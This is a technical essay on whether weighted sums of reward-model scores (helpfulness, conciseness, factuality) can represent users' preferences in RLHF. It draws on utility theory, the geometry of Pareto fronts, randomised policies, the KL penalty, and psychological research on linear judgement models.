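A weighted sum is an additive utility in which every curve is a straight line. The difference is easiest to see in the exchange rate. If the curves are smooth, the amount of factuality that Ben would give up per point of conciseness, for a small change, is

f₂′(C) / f₃′(F)

where f₂′ and f₃′ are the slopes of his curves. An additive utility lets this rate change as C and F change. A weighted sum makes it w₂/w₃ everywhere. In the geometric picture, the indifference curves must already be straight and parallel before we stretch anything.

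Equivalently, if the same number of points is added to the same score of two responses, Ben's preference between them must not change, even if the two responses started with different values of that score. When scores vary continuously, any complete, transitive and continuous preference with this property can be written as a weighted sum.

Bouyssou and Pirlot show that ordinary preferences can easily break this rule. A person prefers three pairs of trousers and no jacket to three jackets and no trousers, but prefers three of each to six pairs of trousers. Under a weighted sum, the first choice means a pair of trousers is worth more than a jacket, and the second means it is worth less. An additive utility can represent both choices, as long as the fourth, fifth and sixth pairs of trousers add less than the first three.

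Helpfulness and factuality could easily behave the same way, with early points worth more than later ones, depending on how developers built the scores. In *Measurable Multiattribute Value Functions* (2022), the decision analyst Smith asks fellow analyst Dyer whether preferential independence isn't enough for an additive value function. Dyer agrees that it is, but replies that anyone who constructs the function for each attribute separately, without asking about trade-offs with another attribute, implicitly assumes that function measures strength of preference.

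Developers who train separate reward models for conciseness and factuality make this assumption when they add the models' scores. In a Bradley–Terry reward model, a larger gap between two answers' scores means that judges agree more often about which answer is better on that quality. But judges can agree almost unanimously that one answer is shorter than another even when Ben hardly cares about the difference, so the gap in scores need not match the difference in value to him.

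### Preferences between gambles

So far Ben has compared finished answers. Comparing two policies means comparing gambles over answers. RLHF ranks these gambles by their average utility, apart from the penalty for drifting from the starting model. That average depends on how much better one answer is than another, not just on their order.

The earlier user's utility, H × F, ranks single answers in the same order as log H + log F, but the two can rank policies differently. Suppose one policy's answers always score 3 on helpfulness and 2 on factuality, while another's score 1 on both half the time and 4 on both the other half. The average of H × F is 6 for the first policy and 8.5 for the second, so the second is better by that measure. The average of log H + log F is about 1.79 for the first policy and 1.39 for the second, which makes the first better.

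For gambles, the condition that makes a utility additive is *additive independence*. It requires Ben to care only about the chances of each level of each score, and not about which levels occur together. Fishburn introduced a condition of this kind in *Independence in Utility Theory with Whole Product Sets* (1965), where he observed that many procedures for rating people and products rely on independence, often without mentioning it. It is enough to check certain 50–50 gambles. Suppose Ben can choose between two assistants:

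- One gives a concise, accurate answer half the time and a long, inaccurate one the other half.
- The other gives a concise, inaccurate answer half the time and a long, accurate one the other half.

Both are concise half the time and accurate half the time, so any additive utility gives them the same average, ½[f₂(concise) + f₂(long) + f₃(accurate) + f₃(inaccurate)], and Ben must be indifferent. Fishburn's example is income over two years. One gamble gives $5,000 in both years or $100,000 in both, and the other gives $5,000 in one year and $100,000 in the other, in either order. He suspected that many people would prefer the second because it guarantees one good year, and he thought the condition more plausible for features unlike each other.

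A weaker condition, *utility independence*, requires only that Ben's preferences between gambles on one score don't depend on the fixed levels of the others. For example, if he would accept a certain risk of a long answer when factuality is high, he must accept the same risk when it is low. Let c and f be his utilities for conciseness and factuality separately, each running from 0 for the worst level to 1 for the best. If each score is utility independent of the other, then

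u = k₂c + k₃f + (1 − k₂ − k₃)cf

where k₂ is the utility of an answer that is best on conciseness and worst on factuality, and k₃ is the utility of the reverse. If k₂ + k₃ = 1, the last term disappears and the utility is additive. Otherwise the form is called multiplicative, because we can rewrite it as

1 + Ku = (1 + Kk₂c)(1 + Kk₃f), where K = (1 − k₂ − k₃)/(k₂k₃)

With three scores, the right-hand side has three such factors.

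Suppose k₂ = 0.3 and k₃ = 0.5. The assistant whose answers are both concise and accurate half the time has an average utility of 0.5, since its answers are worth either 1 or 0. The other assistant averages 0.4, so the user prefers the first because they want conciseness and accuracy in the same answer. If k₂ = 0.6 and k₃ = 0.7 instead, the averages are 0.5 and 0.65, and the user prefers the second assistant, whose answers are always concise or accurate.

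Fishburn and Keeney (1975) show in *Generalized Utility Independence and Some Implications* that if utility has no upper or lower bound, the multiplicative form either reverses some preferences or reduces to the additive form. Preferences reverse because a factor such as 1 + Kk₂c becomes negative when c goes far enough in one direction, and more factuality then lowers the utility. Grades from 0 to 4 are bounded, but the raw outputs of reward models generally aren't, so a developer would have to bound them before multiplying them.

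### Three users who don't fit

Clara, like a user described earlier, prefers short answers unless factuality is low, when she wants to check the reasoning. Hold helpfulness at 3, and suppose that the short answer scores 4 on conciseness and the long one 0. With factuality at 4, her choice of the short answer requires

3w₁ + 4w₂ + 4w₃ > 3w₁ + 4w₃, so w₂ > 0

With factuality at 1, her choice of the long answer requires

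3w₁ + w₃ > 3w₁ + 4w₂ + w₃, so w₂ < 0

No weight is both positive and negative. Curves don't help either, because f₂(4) would have to be both greater and less than f₂(0).

The earlier interaction formula, −0.4C + 0.3CF, can represent Clara's preferences. It equals 0.3 × C × (F − 4/3), so she always prefers more conciseness as long as factuality stays above 4/3. If helpfulness is also fixed and Clara values factuality in itself, her whole utility is a product of two positive factors plus a constant. Taking logarithms of the factors gives an additive utility with the same ranking. Below 4/3, her preference for conciseness reverses, and no transformation can undo that.

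A developer could instead add C × F as a fourth score with its own weight. The utility would then be a weighted sum of the four scores. So whether the same preferences can be written as a weighted sum depends on which scores are in the basis.

David wants answers of about 150 words. He finds 50 words too thin and 300 tiresome. Psychologists call a preferred level like this an *ideal point*. If length has weight w, it adds 50w, 150w and 300w to the scores of answers with 50, 150 and 300 words. A positive weight favours the longest answer, a negative weight favours the shortest, and a weight of zero favours none, so no weight favours the 150-word answer. David's preferences still satisfy preferential independence if he wants 150 words regardless of the other scores. An additive utility with the term −(L − 150)², where L is the number of words, can represent them.

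Emma has a non-compensatory rule that she won't accept an answer with factuality below 2, however helpful or concise it is. Suppose her weights for helpfulness and conciseness are 0.3 and 0.5, so that the maximum score of 4 on both adds 3.2 to the sum. An answer with helpfulness, conciseness and factuality scores of (0, 0, 2) then ranks above one with (4, 4, 1) only if her weight on factuality is greater than 3.2. But with that weight, (0, 0, 4) also ranks above (4, 4, 3). A weighted sum can enforce her floor only if every point of factuality, including those well above the floor, counts for more than full marks on both other scores.

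An additive utility can drop steeply from factuality grade 2 to grade 1 and rise gently above 2. This can represent Emma's preferences if she still ranks unacceptable answers by helpfulness and conciseness. If she regards them all as equally worthless, preferential independence fails, because conciseness matters to her only among acceptable answers. This difference often doesn't affect which response is chosen, since a steep enough drop selects Emma's favourite in both cases whenever at least one available answer is acceptable.

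### One set of scales for everybody

David's problem disappears if we replace the number of words with the distance from 150 words and give it a negative weight. The same trick works for any additive utility. Define new scores

H* = f₁(H), C* = f₂(C), F* = f₃(F)

and the utility becomes H* + C* + F*, a weighted sum in which every weight is 1. For one person, then, the difference between additive and linear preferences is only a matter of how we scale the scores.

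With a shared basis, it becomes a real restriction. All users now have the same rescaled scores, say g₁(H), g₂(C) and g₃(F), and differ only in their weights. For each user i, the curve for factuality must satisfy

f₃ᵢ(F) = w₃ᵢ × g₃(F) + a constant

and likewise for the other qualities. Everyone's curves for a given quality must therefore have the same shape, stretched by different amounts (and turned upside down if the weight is negative). In the geometric picture, one stretching of the axes has to straighten everybody's indifference curves at once.

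Ana and Ben fail this test. Each point of factuality is worth 0.6 to Ana. Ben's utility is curved, so going from 1 to 2 is worth 0.8 to him and going from 3 to 4 is worth 0.1. If we use Ben's curve as the shared score, Ana's weight must be 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 to match her first step and 0.6/0.1 = 6 to match the other. If we keep the original scale, no single weight fits Ben. Choosing other curves to represent their preferences doesn't help either. Fishburn shows that, under the conditions of the Debreu and Luce–Tukey theorems, a person's curves are fixed except for a common unit and a constant added to each. Changing these doesn't affect the ratio between the two steps, which is 8 for Ben and 1 for Ana. If factuality is scored in only a few coarse grades, the curves are less constrained, because many different curves can produce the same ranking.

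The difficulty is more obvious when people have different ideal points. A score based on distance from 150 words suits David, but not a colleague who wants 300. If the system gives that distance a positive weight for her, it will favor answers far from 150 words in either direction, and offer her ten-word answers as readily as 290-word ones.

We can often solve this by adding scores. Since

−(L − a)² = 2aL − L² − a²

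and the last term is the same for every response, a basis containing both L and L² represents everyone whose utility for length is a parabola of this kind. David's weights are 300 and −1, and his colleague's are 600 and −1. More generally, a shared basis works for additive users if it contains enough scores for each quality to build everyone's curve.

For grades from 0 to 4, four scores per quality are always enough. The first is 1 if the response reaches grade 1 and 0 otherwise, the second does the same for grade 2, and so on, so the weight on each score is the value of that step to the user. *Coordinate-wise Polyhedral Method for Eliciting Multivariate Linear Utility and Univariate Nonlinear Utility* (Wei, Liu and Xu, 2026) uses a similar method to learn a curved utility for a single quantity, describing the curve by how much it changes between chosen points. With these scores, three qualities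 need 12 weights per user instead of three, and a system has to learn them all from that user's choices. If length is graded too, the scores would represent the preferences of Ana, Ben, David and Emma (if she ranks unacceptable answers in the usual way). They wouldn't represent Clara's, which need a score that combines two qualities.

### How to test the conditions

Fishburn recommends deliberately looking for violations of the conditions. If a serious search finds none, an additive utility becomes more credible. Most of the conditions take only a few comparisons to test.

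| Condition | What to ask the user | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | Compare three answers in pairs | The choices form a cycle |
| Preferential independence | Choose between two answers that differ in helpfulness and conciseness, with factuality high for both, then low for both | The choice changes |
| Double cancellation | Find two ties that imply a third, as in Fishburn's example | The third pair isn't a tie |
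| Constant exchange rate | Offer one point of factuality for a fixed loss of conciseness, starting from factuality 1 and then from 3 | The user accepts only one of the trades |
| Additive independence | Choose between the two assistants that are each concise half the time and accurate half the time | The user prefers one of them |
| Shared scales | Ask several users how much conciseness they would give up for each step in factuality | The ratios between steps differ between users |

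Completeness is harder to check, because a forced choice hides the fact that someone can't compare two answers. Offering "I can't decide" as a separate reply from "I like them equally" helps. No finite set of comparisons can refute continuity.

A computer can also test directly whether a weighted sum fits a person's choices, since each choice rules out some weight vectors. Clara's choice between accurate answers leaves only those with w₂ > 0, and her choice between doubtful ones rules those out too. Wei and colleagues choose questions that quickly shrink the set of remaining weights, but they assume that the user has a linear utility and answers without error. If no weights remain, at least one of these assumptions is false.

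People make mistakes, so a single reversal proves little and the questions need repeating. Repetition also allows a stricter test. If Ben's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model with an additive utility, the value of factuality cancels whenever two answers are equally factual. With a conciseness weight of 0.5, he should choose an answer four points more concise 88 per cent of the time, whether both answers are accurate or both are doubtful. If he chose it 88 per cent of the time in one case and 60 per cent in the other, an additive utility might still rank his answers correctly, but it would get his choice probabilities wrong.

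The hardest part in practice is writing the answers. Cutting a response from 300 words to 50 usually removes something useful, so its helpfulness score changes along with its conciseness. Even if the scores match, the texts may differ in something the basis leaves out. Perhaps the long answers Clara sees cite their sources and the short ones don't, and she cares about sources only when she is in doubt. To test this, an experimenter could give her long answers with and without sources, keeping the three scores the same. If she prefers long answers only when they cite sources, the basis needs a score for sources, and how much she values that score still depends on factuality.

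## Which responses can a choice of weights select?

Even if a user's preferences aren't linear, some set of weights might still select the response they like best. Ben's utility for factuality is curved, but a weighted sum with weights of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 ranks the ibuprofen answers as he does. Whether such weights exist depends on how the scores of the user's favourite response compare with those of the others.

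### A balanced answer that always loses

Suppose a policy can give three answers to a prompt, and only helpfulness and conciseness matter. Answer A scores 4 for helpfulness and 0 for conciseness, B scores 0 for helpfulness and 4 for conciseness, and C scores 1.8 for both. Felix judges an answer by the lower of its two scores, because he won't finish a long answer and learns nothing from an unhelpful one. He therefore values A and B at 0 and C at 1.8.

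C is Pareto-optimal, since A is less concise and B is less helpful. But no non-negative weights select it. The three totals are

A: 4w₁, B: 4w₂, C: 1.8(w₁ + w₂)

The average of A's and B's totals is 2(w₁ + w₂), which is more than C's total unless both weights are zero. At least one of A and B must reach that average and therefore beat C.

Weights of −1 on both scores would put C first, with a total of −3.6 against −4 for each of the others. But they would also rank an answer that scores 0 on both qualities above all three, so they don't represent Felix's preferences either.

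If C's scores rise to (2.5, 2.5), some weights select it. Let the weights sum to 1. C beats A when 4w₁ < 2.5, so w₁ must be below 0.625. It beats B when 4(1 − w₁) < 2.5, so w₁ must be above 0.375. At (2.1, 2.1) the range shrinks to between 0.475 and 0.525, and at (2, 2) C can at most tie with A and B, at equal weights. Felix prefers C in all these cases, so whether any weights select his preferred response depends on the other responses the policy can write.

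### The convex hull

We can see why by plotting the answers with helpfulness on one axis and conciseness on the other. Each choice of weights defines a set of parallel lines, each joining points with the same total. If we slide a line towards higher totals, the last answer it touches is the winner. Changing the weights tilts the line. When C is at (1.8, 1.8), it lies below the line from A to B, so the sliding line always passes C before it has reached both A and B.

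The *convex hull* of the responses is the region we get by averaging their scores in all possible proportions. Here it is the triangle with corners A, B and C. With finitely many responses, some positive weights rank a response first, possibly tied, exactly when no point in the hull is at least as good on every score and better on one. The halfway point between A and B is (2, 2), which rules out C at (1.8, 1.8) but not at (2.5, 2.5). *DARC* (2026) calls a Pareto-optimal response that passes this test *supported*, because some line touches the hull at that response without cutting through it. The same rule holds for three or more scores, with planes in place of lines.

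Pareto-optimality depends only on the order of the scores, but the hull also depends on their scale. Rescaling the scores can therefore let us select a response that no weights could select before. If we replace every score with its square root, A becomes (2, 0), B becomes (0, 2) and C becomes about (1.34, 1.34), so C wins whenever w₁ is between about 0.33 and 0.67. Adding a score can have the same effect. Suppose C scores 4 on factuality while A and B score 3. On the original scales, weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 give C a total of 2.24 and A and B 2.2 each.

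### Policies that choose at random

Researchers often describe this problem as a proven defect of weighted sums. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) states that linear scalarisation "provably fails" to capture the non-convex parts of a Pareto front, those that lie in a dent, as C does. It cites two standard references on reinforcement learning with several objectives.

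In one of those references, *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014), Roijers, Vamplew and colleagues make the narrower claim that weighted sums miss something only if the utility is nonlinear and the policy must be deterministic. If the policy may randomise, the policies that weighted sums find, together with mixtures of them, are enough. For example, no weights select the third option from rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1), but a policy that picks each of the first two half the time averages (1.5, 1.5), which is better on both objectives. Alternating between the first two can also beat the third, as long as the policy doesn't discount later rewards too heavily.

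The same is true of Felix's three answers. A policy that gives A half the time and B half the time has average scores of (2, 2), so it beats a policy that always gives C. A language model can easily randomise like this by giving half its probability to openings that lead to A and half to openings that lead to B.

Later work confirmed the result more generally. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, proved that the achievable average scores form a convex set even when the policy chooses each action at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state. They say researchers had believed for more than a decade that this set was irregular. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) notes that the set is convex only if stochastic policies are allowed. For language models, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Panacea*, proved that weighted sums recover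 the whole Pareto front if the model can represent every probability distribution over responses and training finds the best policy for every weight vector.

If mixing is forbidden, some Pareto-optimal options can again be impossible to select with any choice of weights. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) gives an example with three permitted decision rules, all Pareto-optimal, where maximizing a weighted sum can select only two.

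Even when mixing is allowed, the right mixture can be hard to find. With equal weights, A, B and every mixture of them total 2, so training could return any of them. With w₁ at 0.51, the best policy always gives A, and at 0.49 it always gives B. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes the general pattern, in which a weighted sum is maximised at a corner of the achievable set and the rest of the front consists of mixtures of corners. Lu, Herman and Yu blame this sensitivity to the weights, along with algorithms that favour deterministic policies, for the poor coverage that others had attributed to weighted sums themselves.

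### One reader, one response

The mixture of A and B beats C on average, but Felix reads only one response. If we average each score across the mixture and then take the lower average, the mixture is worth min(2, 2) = 2 to him. But he gets either A or B, and each is worth 0 to him. Always giving him C is worth 1.8, whether we use the average scores or the response he gets.

We can write the two calculations as

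- utility of expected scores: u(E[H], E[C])
- expected utility: E[u(H, C)]

where H and C are the helpfulness and conciseness of a randomly drawn response and E is the average over draws. Roijers and colleagues drew this distinction for reinforcement learning, where researchers now call the first *scalarised expected returns* (SER) and the second *expected scalarised returns* (ESR). In their example, one action leads to (3, 0) or (0, 3) with equal chance, another always leads to (1, 1), and the utility is the product of the two rewards. Ignoring discounting, the first action is worth 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 by the first calculation and 0 by the second. The other action is worth 1 by both.

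The two calculations always agree for a weighted sum, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. So the distinction matters only for people whose utility isn't linear, who are the people we wanted to find substitute weights for.

The right calculation depends on how people use the policy. *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026) describes a company that processes many videos a day and cares about average power use, throughput and delay. Averaging the scores first suits that company. Expected utility is the right calculation for a patient who will undergo a treatment once. Roijers and colleagues describe a drug policy that gives one patient strong relief with severe side effects and the next patient little of either. Its average scores may look excellent, but neither patient would be happy.

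Someone who asks an assistant a question and reads one answer is more like the patient. So the common criticism of weighted sums is correct for Felix, since no weights select the response he wants. It is wrong only as a claim about the average scores of policies that can randomise freely.

This also affects how to interpret Pareto fronts in alignment research, which usually plot each policy's average scores. A policy that alternates between A and B appears at (2, 2), and so does one that always writes an answer scoring 2 on both qualities, but Felix would get 0 from the first and 2 from the second. *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2023) stresses that the usual Pareto front belongs to the SER setting because it compares expected returns. Researchers would need the scores of individual responses to find out how well a policy serves Felix.

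Research on expected utility developed slowly. Roijers and colleagues knew of no work that used it for sequential decisions with several objectives. In *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2021) still found the setting largely overlooked, and proposed comparing policies by their whole distributions of outcomes. More recently, in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning with Nonlinear Preferences*, Peng, Tian and Fain developed an approximation method for maximising expected utility.

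Many reinforcement-learning algorithms split the value of a decision into an immediate reward plus future rewards. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) explains that a nonlinear utility of the total can't be split this way. This is less of a problem when reward models score each finished response once, because a developer can then train on the lower of the two scores for each response.

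Conversations are harder because some effects build up over several responses. Mertens and colleagues argue that a person may care about more than one timescale at once. Their example is a worker exposed to a toxic substance, who can be harmed by a single large dose, a month's total or years of low exposure. Similarly, a user might dislike both a very long answer and too much reading over a day.

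### What the KL penalty does to the balanced answer

So far we have ignored the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, which RLHF places on drifting from the starting model, or *reference policy*, π₀. With a penalty of size β, the ideal policy is proportional to π₀(y|x)·exp((w₁H + w₂C)/β), as in the earlier solution for RLHF.

Under this formula, any response that the reference policy can produce, including C, keeps some probability. Suppose C scores (1.8, 1.8), the reference policy produces A, B and C equally often, and the developer trains with equal weights.

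| β | Probability of A | Probability of B | Probability of C | Felix's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.60 |
| 1 | 35.5% | 35.5% | 29.0% | 0.52 |
| 0.2 | 42.2% | 42.2% | 15.5% | 0.28 |
| 0.05 | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% | 0.02 |

The average weighted sum rises from 1.93 towards 2, while Felix's expected utility falls almost to zero, which is lower than he would get from the untrained model.

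Training lowers C's probability for any weights that sum to 1 and every value of β. With any such weights, C's total is 1.8, while the three totals average 1.93 under the reference policy. Training raises a response's probability only if its exponential term is above average. The average of the exponentials is at least the exponential of the average, so C's term is below average. If the reference policy already strongly favours C, C can remain the most likely answer, but training still shifts the odds towards A or B. If Felix's own utility replaces the weighted sum in the formula, with β at 1, C's probability is 75 per cent.

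The penalty does solve the problem of sensitivity to small changes in weights. Suppose only A and B are available and equally likely before training. Without the penalty, a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness makes the policy give A every time. With β at 1, it gives A 52 per cent of the time, rising smoothly as the weight increases. Lu, Herman and Yu used a similar remedy, adding a reward for randomness. They proved that every point on the modified front corresponds to some weights, and that the selected point moves continuously as the weights change. On four simulated robots, their algorithm outperformed earlier ones based on weighted sums and gave more consistent results across training runs, but too large a reward for randomness lowered performance. The smoothness doesn't help Felix, because it comes from mixing two answers that are both worthless to him.

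*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) found that two widely used reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, fell well short of the theoretical optimum in tests on safety and summarisation. A simpler method called best-of-N, which samples N responses and returns the one with the highest reward, came close. Best-of-N would be no better for Felix, though, because with equal weights it returns C only if all N samples are C. With four samples, the chance of that is 1 in 81.

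### When the model has limited capacity

The results about randomised policies assume that the model can represent the mixtures. A smaller model may not be able to, and then even the set of average scores it can achieve can be non-convex.

In *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) analysed simple linear networks that perform several prediction tasks. The tasks share a hidden layer, which turns the input into a few intermediate numbers. If there are at least as many of these numbers as tasks, the network can do its best on every task at once, and any positive weights select that solution. If there are fewer, improving one task can make another worse. In an example with three tasks and one hidden number, the achievable results form four intersecting surfaces. A balanced Pareto-optimal solution lies in a valley where three of these surfaces meet, and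 no weights select it. Hu and colleagues propose randomising between networks as a remedy.

It is unclear how much this matters for language models, which are much larger and aren't linear. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) points out that varying the weights is enough to explore the front in convex problems, and asks whether neural networks are different. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that in several experiments, well-tuned weighted sums matched or outperformed specialised methods. Zhong and colleagues consider their assumptions about model capacity easy to satisfy, although their method trains only a small set of added parameters. One way to check would be to train a model to imitate an equal mixture of two existing policies. If it succeeds, the front has no dent at the midpoint between them.

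### Changing the weights during training

Lu, Wang and colleagues propose adjusting rewards during training to overcome the limits of fixed weights. They trained Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter language model, on the Math500 set of maths problems. They used simple rules to score each answer 0 or 1 for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. An answer counted as concise if its length compared well with the average of earlier answers, and as clear if it set out explicit steps with words such as "first" and "second".

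One comparison of two methods used three fixed weightings: accuracy-focused (0.5, 0.25, 0.25), balanced (about a third each) and efficiency-focused (0.25, 0.375, 0.375).

The hypervolume-guided method keeps the user's weights but multiplies all rewards by a larger factor after the model reaches a new point on the Pareto front. This changes how strongly the model learns at each step, but not how much conciseness makes up for a given loss of accuracy. With GRPO and accuracy-focused weights, the method improved all three measures, raising accuracy from 83.2 to 85.0 per cent and cutting the average length from 701 to 619 tokens. With balanced weights, accuracy fell slightly, from 83.2 to 82.5 per cent.

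The gradient-based method changes the weights themselves and doesn't use a user's preferences at all. It gives more weight to a quality if learning it still changes the model a lot, and if those changes also help with the other qualities. The weight on conciseness soon fell to about 0.2, because the model learned to be brief quickly, while the weight on accuracy kept growing. The results with GRPO were as follows, averaged over the versions of the model on each Pareto front:

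| Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy-focused | 0.836 | 831 | 0.948 |
| Balanced | 0.830 | 861 | 0.960 |
| Efficiency-focused | 0.835 | 842 | 0.950 |
| Gradient-based | 0.836 | 650 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based method also did better on all three measures with REINFORCE, another training algorithm. With a third, RLOO, it gave shorter and clearer answers than any fixed weighting, but its accuracy was 82 per cent, against 83 for the efficiency-focused weights. Across the three algorithms, the fixed weights needed about 70 training steps to reach their Pareto front, and the gradient-based method needed an average of 6.1 fewer to reach its own. The hypervolume-guided method needed 2.5 fewer steps than the fixed weights with GRPO, but slightly more with the other two algorithms.

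These are useful gains, but they don't show that fixed weights have a geometric limit. To show that, the new method would have to find a policy that no fixed weights would rank highest. With GRPO, the gradient-based results are at least as good as all three fixed-weight results on every measure, so any positive weights would rank them higher. The fixed-weight runs apparently stopped short of the best policy for their own weights, an optimisation failure that a better training procedure might fix without changing the weights.

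Lu, Wang and colleagues also argue that a model's scores depend on its parameters in a highly nonlinear way. This can make training difficult, but it doesn't imply that the set of achievable scores has a dent. For example, a policy that chooses A with probability σ(θ) and B otherwise depends nonlinearly on θ, yet its average scores all lie on the straight line between A's scores and B's.

A stronger test would need qualities that conflict, many more fixed weightings and enough training for each. Lu, Wang and colleagues found such conflicts in two other models, Ministral-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where shorter answers were consistently less accurate. Their methods brought only limited gains on those models.

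## Do people combine criteria linearly when they judge things?

The limits on what weights can select matter only if people's preferences aren't linear, and psychologists have been testing that since the 1950s. Much of their evidence comes from one dataset. The American psychologist Paul Meehl collected personality-test results for 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics, each clearly diagnosed with psychosis or neurosis. The test, the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory, describes a patient with 11 scores. Meehl asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every patient from least to most psychotic using only those scores. Clinicians traditionally believed that the pattern of scores mattered more than any single score, so these judges seemed especially likely to depart from a weighted sum.

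Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used regression to fit a weighted sum to each clinician's ratings. On average, the sum correlated 0.77 with the ratings it was fitted to, so it accounted for about 59 per cent of their variation. The other 41 per cent could come from a non-linear rule or from inconsistency, since a tired or distracted clinician may rate the same profile differently on another day. Goldberg noted that in many such studies, a weighted sum predicted a judge's ratings about as well as the judge's consistency allowed.

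His data can also help separate the two explanations, because he averaged the 29 clinicians' ratings of each patient. In the largest sample, of 200 patients, a weighted sum failed to explain about 29 per cent of the variation in a typical clinician's ratings and about 12 per cent of the variation in the average ratings. If the unexplained variation were all independent error, averaging 29 clinicians' ratings should have cut it to between 1 and 2 per cent. The clinicians' ratings therefore seem to have shared a pattern that a weighted sum missed. Some of that pattern may come from the procedure, which forced the ratings into a bell-shaped distribution. This would make the ratings nonlinear even if the clinicians used a linear rule.

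Goldberg was mainly interested in accuracy. The weighted sums fitted to the clinicians' ratings correlated 0.31 with the actual diagnoses, compared with 0.28 for the clinicians themselves, because an equation doesn't vary from day to day as a clinician's judgement does. But the average of all 29 clinicians' ratings correlated 0.35 with the diagnoses, slightly better than the 0.33 of the weighted sum fitted to that average. We would expect this if the non-linear part of their judgement contained a little useful information.

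A diagnosis can be right or wrong whatever the clinician thinks, so an equation can be more accurate than the clinician. Ben's preferences between answers have no such outside standard, so a weighted sum that disagrees with what he would consistently choose is wrong about his preferences.

### Why crude weights predict well

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, reported that linear models can predict well even when their weights are inaccurate. In 1974, he and Bernard Corrigan had reanalysed five studies, replacing the fitted weights with random ones. They drew 10,000 sets of weights per study, fixing only the sign of each weight so that favourable attributes always raised the prediction. They also tried equal weights. Both methods used scores that had been put on a common scale. The table gives correlations with the true outcome.

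| What people predicted | Judges | Weighted sum fitted to judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Best possible weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Students' grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Students' grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Later ratings by teaching staff | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.54 |
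| Assigned values of ellipses | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Random weights did about as well as weights fitted to the judges' judgments, and equal weights did better. Dawes concluded that people are good at choosing which information to consider but bad at combining it.

The ellipses are the most revealing case because we know the true rule and it isn't linear. The experimenters gave each ellipse the value ij + jk + ik, where i, j and k are its size, eccentricity and greyness. If each runs from 1 to 5, one more point of size adds j + k to the value, which ranges from 2 to 10 depending on the other two qualities. In a weighted sum, one more point of size always adds the same amount. Yet if all combinations are equally common, the plain total i + j + k correlates 0.97 with the true value.

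It does so because the rule is *monotone*, meaning that more of any quality always raises the value, which Dawes requires to hold whatever the levels of the other scores. A straight line follows most rising curves fairly closely. For example, Ben's curved utility for factuality correlates 0.97 with a straight line across the five grades. Even Felix's utility, which is the lower of an answer's helpfulness and conciseness scores, looks roughly linear. It correlates 0.86 with the sum of the two scores if all 25 pairs of grades from 0 to 4 are equally common.

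Weights matter less when the scores are positively correlated. If X and Y are unrelated scores on the same scale, X + 2Y and 2X + Y correlate 0.80. That rises to 0.93 if X and Y correlate 0.5, as cleanliness and room quality might in hotels, and falls to 0.50 if they correlate −0.5. Dawes limits his claim to scores that aren't negatively correlated, but helpfulness and conciseness may well be negatively correlated, since a fuller answer is usually longer.

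Noise in the ratings hides any remaining difference. Suppose Ben rates the same answers twice and his two sets of ratings correlate 0.7. Even his exact utility function can then correlate only about 0.84 with either set, while the straight line reaches 0.81.

Linear equations may also fit people's judgements because the tasks are linear. Dracup, in a thesis on how people learn to make such judgements, argued that this explained the fit in real-life tasks, and that people had no particular tendency to think linearly. If someone learns to predict a linear outcome well, a linear equation will fit their judgements, whatever rule they would use on other tasks.

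In 1960 the psychologist Paul Hoffman called the equations fitted to people's judgments *paramorphic*, meaning that they reproduce the judgments without describing how people reached them.

### Looking for rules that don't compensate

In 1970 Hillel Einhorn proposed two equations for judges who don't let strengths make up freely for weaknesses. One approximates a *conjunctive* rule, under which an option must do well on everything. The other approximates a *disjunctive* rule, under which one outstanding quality is enough. For helpfulness and conciseness, they are

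conjunctive: u = Hᵃ × Cᵇ

disjunctive: u = 1 / ((k − H)ᵃ × (k − C)ᵇ)

where a and b are positive and k is a number just above the top score. With a and b both equal to 1, the conjunctive equation gives an answer scoring 4 and 1 the same utility as one scoring 2 and 2, whereas a sum with equal weights prefers the first.

Both equations become additive when you take logarithms, as H × F did, so a higher score on one criterion can still make up for some of a lower score on another, provided neither is zero. They use a sum of curved functions to approximate a non-compensatory rule. A poor fit doesn't show that a judge adds the scores, because the judge might use a cut-off or another rule that these curves don't resemble.

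Ganzach and Czaczkes (1995), in *On detecting nonlinear noncompensatory judgment strategies*, compared Einhorn's equations with newer ones on 12 datasets. One of these, the *scatter model*, adds a single term to a weighted sum to measure how far apart an option's scores are. A negative coefficient on this term penalises uneven options, as a conjunctive judge would, and a positive one rewards them. With two scores, it can represent Felix exactly:

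min(H, C) = ½(H + C) − ½|H − C|

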